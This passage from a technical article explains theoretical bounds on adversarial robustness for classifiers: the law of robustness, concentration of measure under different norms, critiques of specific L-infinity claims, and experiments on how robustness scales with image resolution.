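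If the class contains M functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most M·exp(−N·d/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(N·d/ln M). A class with p parameters of bounded size is infinite, but a finite grid of functions approximates it closely, with ln M equal to p times a logarithmic factor. Substituting this for ln M gives the law for exact fits. For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke show that a network with error below σ² must correlate with the random part of the labels, and they bound that correlation in the same way.

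The factor d comes from concentration. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the concentration assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and obtain a bound of order √(N/p) for arbitrary bounded data.

For example, take 60,000 inputs in 784 dimensions with random labels of −1 or 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant | Distance needed to rise from −1 to 1 at that slope |
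|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 0.071 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 0.23 |
| 6,000,000 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 47,000,000 | 1 | 2 |

Two random inputs are about 1.41 apart. If the network has one parameter per example, its output must change steeply enough somewhere to go from one label to the other within a twentieth of that distance.

### What a smooth fit looks like

The law is nearly the best possible. Random inputs in high dimensions are almost always at least 1 apart, so a function can fit the training data by being zero everywhere except for a bump around each input, with height equal to that input's label. Storing the inputs and labels takes N·(d+1) numbers, and the function's Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with N or d.

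This function memorises the noise and outputs values close to zero at new inputs. Every smooth function is similarly limited on a single concentrated distribution, because its output typically varies by only about L/√d between new inputs, which is 0.036 for L = 1 and d = 784. A smooth network can separate two classes by a wide margin only if the data is a mixture of concentrated distributions, such as one cluster per class. The law also covers such mixtures if the number of clusters is small compared with N.

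The bound depends on label noise. The concentric spheres have no label noise, and a robust rule with a single parameter labels every point on them correctly. A network can also avoid the bound if training stops once its error reaches the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real image data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, they assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, for which the law predicts that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Those experiments measured L∞ robustness on new images, whereas the law concerns L2 robustness and training error.

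For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. This assumes that the data has an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate that the dimension is about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. The prediction therefore depends mainly on a dimension that nobody has measured reliably.

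### Unbounded weights and log-concave data

The law requires weights of bounded size, and Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with unbounded weights that violates it. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds for two-layer networks without this limit. Shmalo (2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*.

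Each ReLU unit creates a crease in the function along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces can't cancel, so a function with Lipschitz constant L changes slope by at most 2L across any crease. One can therefore rewrite the function with bounded weights, however large the original weights are, and the grid argument works again.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) weakens the assumption about the data. The probability of a deviation t may fall like exp(−t·√d/L) instead of exp(−t²·d/L²). The weaker assumption allows independent coordinates with density proportional to exp(−|x|), which violate the original assumption for every constant c.

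Let Q be the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term for the confidence level. If Q is at most 61·N, the bound keeps its original order, √(N·d/Q). For much larger models, it falls to the order of N·√d/Q, and Peter constructs log-concave data for which this loss actually occurs.

The change matters most for the size of a smooth network, because the weaker premise lowers the minimum Q that the law requires from order N·d to order N·√d. For d = 150,528, that is about 388 parameters per example instead of 150,528, ignoring constants and logarithms. For general log-concave data, the bound is weaker by a further factor of √(log d). A proof of the KLS conjecture, announced in 2026, removes this factor by showing that the largest variance in any direction controls the concentration of such data.

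### Classifiers with discrete outputs

A classifier that outputs only −1 or 1 jumps at its decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of the score whose sign gives the label depends on the score's scale, since multiplying the score by ten multiplies the constant by ten without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from a random input to the nearest input with a different prediction. If each input's distance is counted as positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, the resulting function has Lipschitz constant 1, so concentration applies to it.

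Suppose that every classifier in a finite class has a true error rate of at least R. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, with p at least N. With high probability, any classifier whose training error is at most R − ε then has an average distance of at most the order of

(1/ε)·√(p/(N·d)).

A distance that doesn't shrink as d grows therefore requires p of order N·d, as in the original law. For classes with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar bound on the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio is at most the average distance to the boundary.

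On a single concentrated distribution, however, extra parameters can't make a balanced classifier robust. On the sphere, for example, Lévy's inequality limits the average distance from an input to the decision boundary to about 0.8/√d. A classifier can do much better only if it gives nearly all new inputs the same label, for example by switching labels only in tiny regions around some training inputs. Like the original law, the result is more relevant to mixtures, and von Berg and colleagues say their method extends to them.

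They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. The average distance at which an attack changed the prediction grew with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the direction of the law but doesn't test its rate or its premise about the data. Size alone also doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which a model with fixed random features remained fragile however many parameters it had, while another type of model became robust at about N·d parameters.

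## How the bounds compare across dimensions and norms

At n = 10,000, the budget that brings half of all inputs within reach of a 1% error region is about 2% of the typical distance between two random inputs, whether the data is uniform on the sphere, Gaussian, uniform in the cube or made of fair bits. The table also gives this share for other norms and for colour images with 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels) and 150,528 values (224 by 224).

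| Data and distance | Budget | Typical distance | Share, n = 3,072 | Share, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere, L2 | 2.33/√n | √2 | 3.0% | 0.42% |
| Standard Gaussian, L2 | 2.33 | √(2n) | 3.0% | 0.42% |
| Standard Gaussian, L1 | 2.33√n | 1.13n | 3.7% | 0.53% |
| Unit cube, L2 | 0.93 | √(n/6) | 4.1% | 0.59% |
| Unit cube, L1 | 0.93√n | n/3 | 5.0% | 0.72% |
| Fair bits, Hamming | 1.17√n | n/2 | 4.2% | 0.60% |
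| Unit cube, L0 | 2.11√n | n | 3.8% | 0.54% |
| Standard Gaussian, L∞ | 2.33 | about 2√(ln n) | 45% | 36% |
| Unit cube, L∞ | 0.93 | nearly 1 | 94% | 93% |

In the first seven rows, the larger image has 49 times as many values and a seventh of the share. In the L∞ rows, the share hardly shrinks at all. (The Gaussian L∞ shares use typical distances of 5.2 and 6.5, which are slightly below the limiting formula.)

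The cube's L2 budget of 0.93, spread evenly over an image with n = 3,072 values, changes each value by about 0.017, or four of the 255 steps between black and white. At n = 150,528, each value changes by less than one step. The L0 budget at n = 3,072 is 117 values, although the average distance to an error is at most 84.

The share also depends on the norm used to measure the change. For bit strings, L2 distance is the square root of Hamming distance, so at n = 3,072, 65 flips are 4.2% of the typical Hamming distance but 21% of the typical L2 distance. Comparisons between spaces are therefore safest within a single norm.

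### Exact constants and upper bounds

The budgets for the sphere, Gaussian data and fair bits are exact, at least for large n, because some error region requires that much. The budgets for the cube are only upper bounds. A result of Bobkov and Houdré (1999) explains why the cube has no equally simple answer. *Characterization of Gaussian measures by the isoperimetric property of half-spaces* proves that, for inputs whose coordinates are independent and have the same distribution, the half-spaces cut off by a limit on the first coordinate can be the best regions only if that distribution is Gaussian.

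The next table shows how loose the cube's bounds might be by giving the budgets for particular regions. Each region fills 1% of the cube at n = 3,072, and each entry is the budget needed to reach that region from half of all inputs.

| Error region | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value above 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| First two values both below 0.1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
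| Highest average value | 38 | 37 | 0.67 | 0.012 |
| Most values above one half | 65 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| Guarantee for every region | 117 | 51 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The best region for a defender depends on the attacker's norm. A region defined by how many values are above one half gives the best protection here against an attacker who can change only a few values, but very little against one who can change every value slightly. A region that depends on a single value is weak against the first attacker and strong against the second.

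In L2, another region is harder to reach than any in the table. It consists of the points whose first three values lie within 0.27 of a corner of the three-dimensional cube, and reaching it from half of all inputs requires a budget of 0.72. The true L2 budget is therefore between 0.72 and 0.93, or 3.2% to 4.1% of the typical distance. The cube may be almost as concentrated as the sphere, and much of the difference between them in the first table may come from the looseness of the bound.

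Loose constants matter more than they may seem to, because the share of bits flipped shrinks like 1/√n, so doubling the budget has the same effect as dividing the dimension by four. For fair bits, Talagrand's simple bound gives 2.30√n flips, about twice the exact figure of 1.17√n from Diochnos and colleagues. Talagrand's bound at n = 3,072 therefore gives about the same share as the exact theorem at n = 784, the size of an MNIST digit.

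### Why L∞ is different

An L∞ budget of r lets an attacker change each of the n values by r, for a total L2 length of r√n. The guaranteed L∞ budget is still not √n times smaller than the L2 budget, because the error region may depend on only one coordinate. If a classifier errs on Gaussian data exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, the attacker must raise that coordinate, and changing the others has no effect.

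Prescott and colleagues prove that, for standard Gaussian data, a half-space that depends on one coordinate expands least among regions of equal probability, under L∞ distance and every Lp distance with p above 2. These distances are never greater than the L2 distance, so expanding a region by r in any of them covers at least its L2 expansion by r. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a region of probability Φ(a) therefore expands to probability at least Φ(a + r), and the half-space expands to exactly Φ(a + r).

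Other half-spaces are much easier to reach. The L∞ distance to a half-space is the L2 distance divided by |w₁| + … + |w_n|, where w is the unit vector perpendicular to the half-space's boundary. For half of all inputs, the L∞ perturbation needed to reach a half-space containing 1% of inputs is at most 2.33 if the half-space depends on one coordinate, 0.23 if it depends equally on 100, and 0.042 if it depends equally on all 3,072. If w points in a random direction, the figure is about 0.053. A typical linear classifier is therefore very vulnerable to L∞ attacks in high dimensions, although no theorem about all error regions can show this.

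The cube behaves similarly. A common attack for testing image classifiers changes each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031. The table shows how four regions that each fill 1% of the cube grow under this attack at n = 3,072.

| Error region | Share of the cube after expansion by 8/255 |
|---|---|
| First value above 0.99 | 4.1% |
| First two values both below 0.1 | 1.7% |
| First four values all below 0.316 | 1.5% |
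| Highest average value | over 99.9% |

The bound for every region is 1.2%, which is nearly the best possible at this budget. Shafahi and colleagues likewise conclude that their L∞ guarantee is weak because some sets expand nearly as slowly as their bound allows, not because their method failed.

The guarantee can become useful when there are many classes. Suppose a class is spread evenly over 0.1% of the cube, and the classifier also assigns its label to 0.1% of the cube. The other labels cover the remaining 99.9%, and expanding that region by the perturbation budget takes in a good part of the 0.1% left over. With a budget of 8/255, at least 23% of the class is misclassified or within reach of another label. With a budget of 0.1, the figure is at least 58%. Real image classes fill far less of the cube, which makes the guarantee empty again.

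Prescott and colleagues searched image data for half-spaces that expand slowly, favoring directions w in which the data varies a lot and |w₁| + … + |w_n| is small. They first tested the search on 30,000 samples of Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where the exact answer is known. At r = 1, a 5% region must expand to at least 26.0%, and their half-space expanded to 26.4%. The best region found by an earlier method, which built regions from boxes, expanded to 90%. A search that considers the wrong shapes can therefore make data look far more concentrated than it is.

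On MNIST, as on CIFAR-10, expanding the half-space in L∞ distance added few images. The half-space contained 1.3% of the test images before expansion and 2.0% after an expansion of 0.4, which allows every pixel to change by up to 40% of the range from black to white.

### The small coordinates of the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues note that the L∞ guarantee looks much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. At n = 3,072, half of the sphere lies within an L∞ distance of 0.042 of any error region that covers 1% of it. On the cube, the region where the first coordinate exceeds 0.99 also covers 1%, but reaching it from half of the cube takes an L∞ distance of up to 0.49.

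The difference comes mostly from the size of the coordinates. A typical coordinate on the unit sphere is about 1/√n, or 0.018, so a change of 0.042 is more than twice its size. Two random points on the sphere are about 0.094 apart in L∞, so the budget is 45% of the typical distance, the same share as for Gaussian data. On the cube, the true budget is at least 0.61, so the share is between 62% and 94%. Relative to typical distances, the sphere is still more favourable to the attacker, but by a factor of about two at most.

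### Does an L∞ guarantee survive in high dimensions?

Suppose the coordinates are independent and all have the same fixed distribution. A region that depends on only a few coordinates exists in every higher dimension too, so an L∞ guarantee can't get stronger as n grows. It can get weaker, and mathematicians have studied when this happens, often calling L∞ expansion "uniform enlargement".

*Dimension Free Weak Concentration of Measure Phenomenon* (Bobkov and Houdré, 1995) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the distribution of one coordinate for a large enough L∞ expansion to have a guarantee that holds in every dimension. *Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions* (Barthe and Huou, 2017) characterises the isoperimetric inequalities that carry over from one space to products of many copies, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of copies. *Isoperimetric problem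 for uniform enlargement* (1997) gives asymptotically optimal regions for infinitely many independent, exponentially distributed coordinates.

The guarantee can fail when coordinates take very large values. Suppose each coordinate exceeds t with probability 1/t for every t ≥ 1, and a classifier errs when all n coordinates are below some limit. For an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.22n, and half of all inputs have every coordinate below 1.44n. To cause errors on half of all inputs, the attacker therefore needs an L∞ budget of about 1.23n, which grows in proportion to the dimension. The guarantee can also fail when the distribution has gaps. If every coordinate is 0 or 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget below 1 can't turn any input into another possible input.

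### A claimed L∞ budget of order 1/√n

Dohmatob states a much stronger L∞ result for data in flat space. If a class satisfies the transport inequality with constant σ, it claims that a budget slightly above

σ·√(2·ln(1/error))/√n

is enough to fool every imperfect classifier on most of the class. This would mean that the L∞ budget shrinks like 1/√n.

To convert the L2 theorem to L∞, the proof needs every point within L2 distance r√n of the error region to be within L∞ distance r. It cites the fact that the L2 length of a change is at most √n times its L∞ length, but this implies only the reverse, that every point within L∞ distance r is within L2 distance r√n. The needed inclusion fails because a change to a single coordinate has equal L2 and L∞ lengths, so it can be longer than r in L∞ while staying within r√n in L2.

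The one-coordinate region is therefore a counterexample to Dohmatob's L∞ result itself. Suppose a class follows a standard Gaussian with n = 3,072, and the classifier errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. At an L∞ budget of 0.11, Dohmatob's formula implies that less than 1% of the class is safe, but the true figure is 98.7%. The correct general statement uses the L2 budget without dividing it by √n. The L1 version is sound because a change's L1 length is at most √n times its L2 length.

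Dohmatob also trained a network on two simulated Gaussian classes whose means differed by the same amount in every coordinate. Its accuracy fell rapidly once the L∞ budget passed the predicted value. This drop fits the analysis of half-spaces, because the most accurate classifier on such data weights every coordinate equally, and no linear classifier is more vulnerable to L∞ attacks. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim about all classifiers.

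For some tasks, an L∞ budget of order 1/√n is enough to defeat every accurate classifier. Dohmatob restates a theorem of this kind by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label is 1 or −1. One coordinate equals the label 70% of the time, and each of the others is normal with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. With 3,072 of these weak coordinates, a classifier that averages them can be 99% accurate when η = 0.055. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.11 can shift each weak coordinate so that it has exactly the distribution of the other class. According to the theorem, any classifier with 99% accuracy then has at most 2.3% accuracy under attack. This happens because the two classes are close together in L∞, not because every region of each class expands quickly.

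### More pixels without more information

Adding pixels to an image doesn't necessarily change the classification problem. Shafahi and colleagues show this by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels n by b². They prove that the L2 budget needed to fool every classifier then grows by exactly a factor of b.

1. Any classifier for enlarged images also gives a classifier for the originals, which enlarges each image first. Enlarging repeats every change b² times, so its L2 length grows by a factor of b. An attack of length r on the original image therefore becomes an attack of length br on the enlarged one.
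2. Any classifier for the originals also gives one for enlarged images, which first averages each block. Averaging divides the L2 length of a change by at least b, so an attack of length br on the enlarged image becomes an attack of length at most r on the original.

The distance between two images also grows by a factor of b, so the ratio of the budget to the typical distance doesn't depend on n. Shafahi and colleagues remark that similar results hold for every Lp distance, including L0. The averaging argument works for L1, L2 and L∞, but not for L0, because changing a single pixel changes its block's average.

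In experiments on digit images, ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool when trained on enlarged images than on the original 28 by 28 ones, even though the theorem allows enlarging to increase L2 robustness. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. The perturbation size at which attacks succeeded doubled each time the image side doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels.

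Shafahi and colleagues suspect the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit. The scaling isn't strong evidence for this, because a network far from the limit would show the same scaling if it learned to average each block and classify the result. The experiment does show that the ordinary networks were more fragile on enlarged digits because of poor training, not dimension itself.

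Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. The two datasets have almost the same dimension, 3,136 and 3,072, and ten classes each. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so dimension alone doesn't determine robustness. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the photographs being more varied, which would lower the density bound U_c and strengthen the theorem's guarantee. But they did not measure U_c, and the datasets differ in other ways, such as how far apart the classes are, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

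### The same pictures at four resolutions

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, whereas a real photograph at higher resolution does. In a study from June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that n rose from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subjects stayed the same. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
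- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

For each dataset and resolution, they trained four types of network in four ways, for a total of 192 networks: ordinary training, adversarial training, and training on images cleaned up by JPEG compression or by a denoising network. They attacked each network in small steps and recorded the mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The table gives this figure for the most robust network in each case, and the L2 distance it implies.

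| Dataset | Squared change, 64 pixels a side | Squared change, 400 pixels a side | Fall | L2 distance, 64 | L2 distance, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 0.93 | 1.2 |

As dimension increased, adversarial examples needed less change per pixel, but their total L2 distance rose on all three datasets. The researchers' conclusion that they become easier to make in higher dimensions is therefore true only per pixel. The squared change per value would fall 39-fold if the L2 distance stayed constant, as it does for uniform data in the cube, and wouldn't fall at all if the images were merely enlarged. The results lie between these two cases, with ResynthDB closest to constant distance. The cube theorem can't explain them because these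 image classes fill too little of the cube.

The size of the fall also depends on which networks we compare. The most robust VegSeed network was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels a side and an adversarially trained ResNet50 at the higher resolutions. For ResNet50 alone, the fall was about 6-fold instead of 15-fold.

The averaging argument suggests that much of this extra vulnerability is avoidable. A classifier for images 256 pixels a side could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels, then use a classifier for 64 by 64 images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would withstand at least as much change per pixel as the smaller one. The high dimension of the input therefore doesn't by itself force the change per pixel to fall. On VegSeed, though, the best network at 256 pixels withstood only about a ninth as much as the best at 64. The averaging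 classifier might be less accurate, since networks in the study typically made more mistakes at low resolution. It would also need training on averaged images, because the researchers shrank theirs by interpolation.

The networks based on CLIP resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so their input had the same dimension whatever the original resolution. With ordinary training, the squared change needed to fool them still fell 10-fold on VegSeed as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The number of values entering the network therefore can't fully explain the trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of it comes from geometry, the data or the networks' architecture.

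They also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce a particular wrong label. For the cube, they prove that if every label covers at least a fixed share V₀ of the volume, targeting adds at most √(ln(1/V₀)/π) to the L2 budget. This is the distance needed to bring half of the cube within reach of the target label. For V₀ = 1%, it is 1.21 in every dimension, so it shrinks relative to the typical distance between inputs as the dimension grows. Like the theorem for untargeted attacks, this result gives no useful guarantee for these images.

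In the experiments, the squared change for an average targeted attack was two to four times that for an untargeted one, so targeting a particular wrong label took fairly little extra change at every resolution. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on ResynthDB. The extra L2 distance for a targeted attack did not consistently stay constant or shrink. It fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed, but rose from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB.
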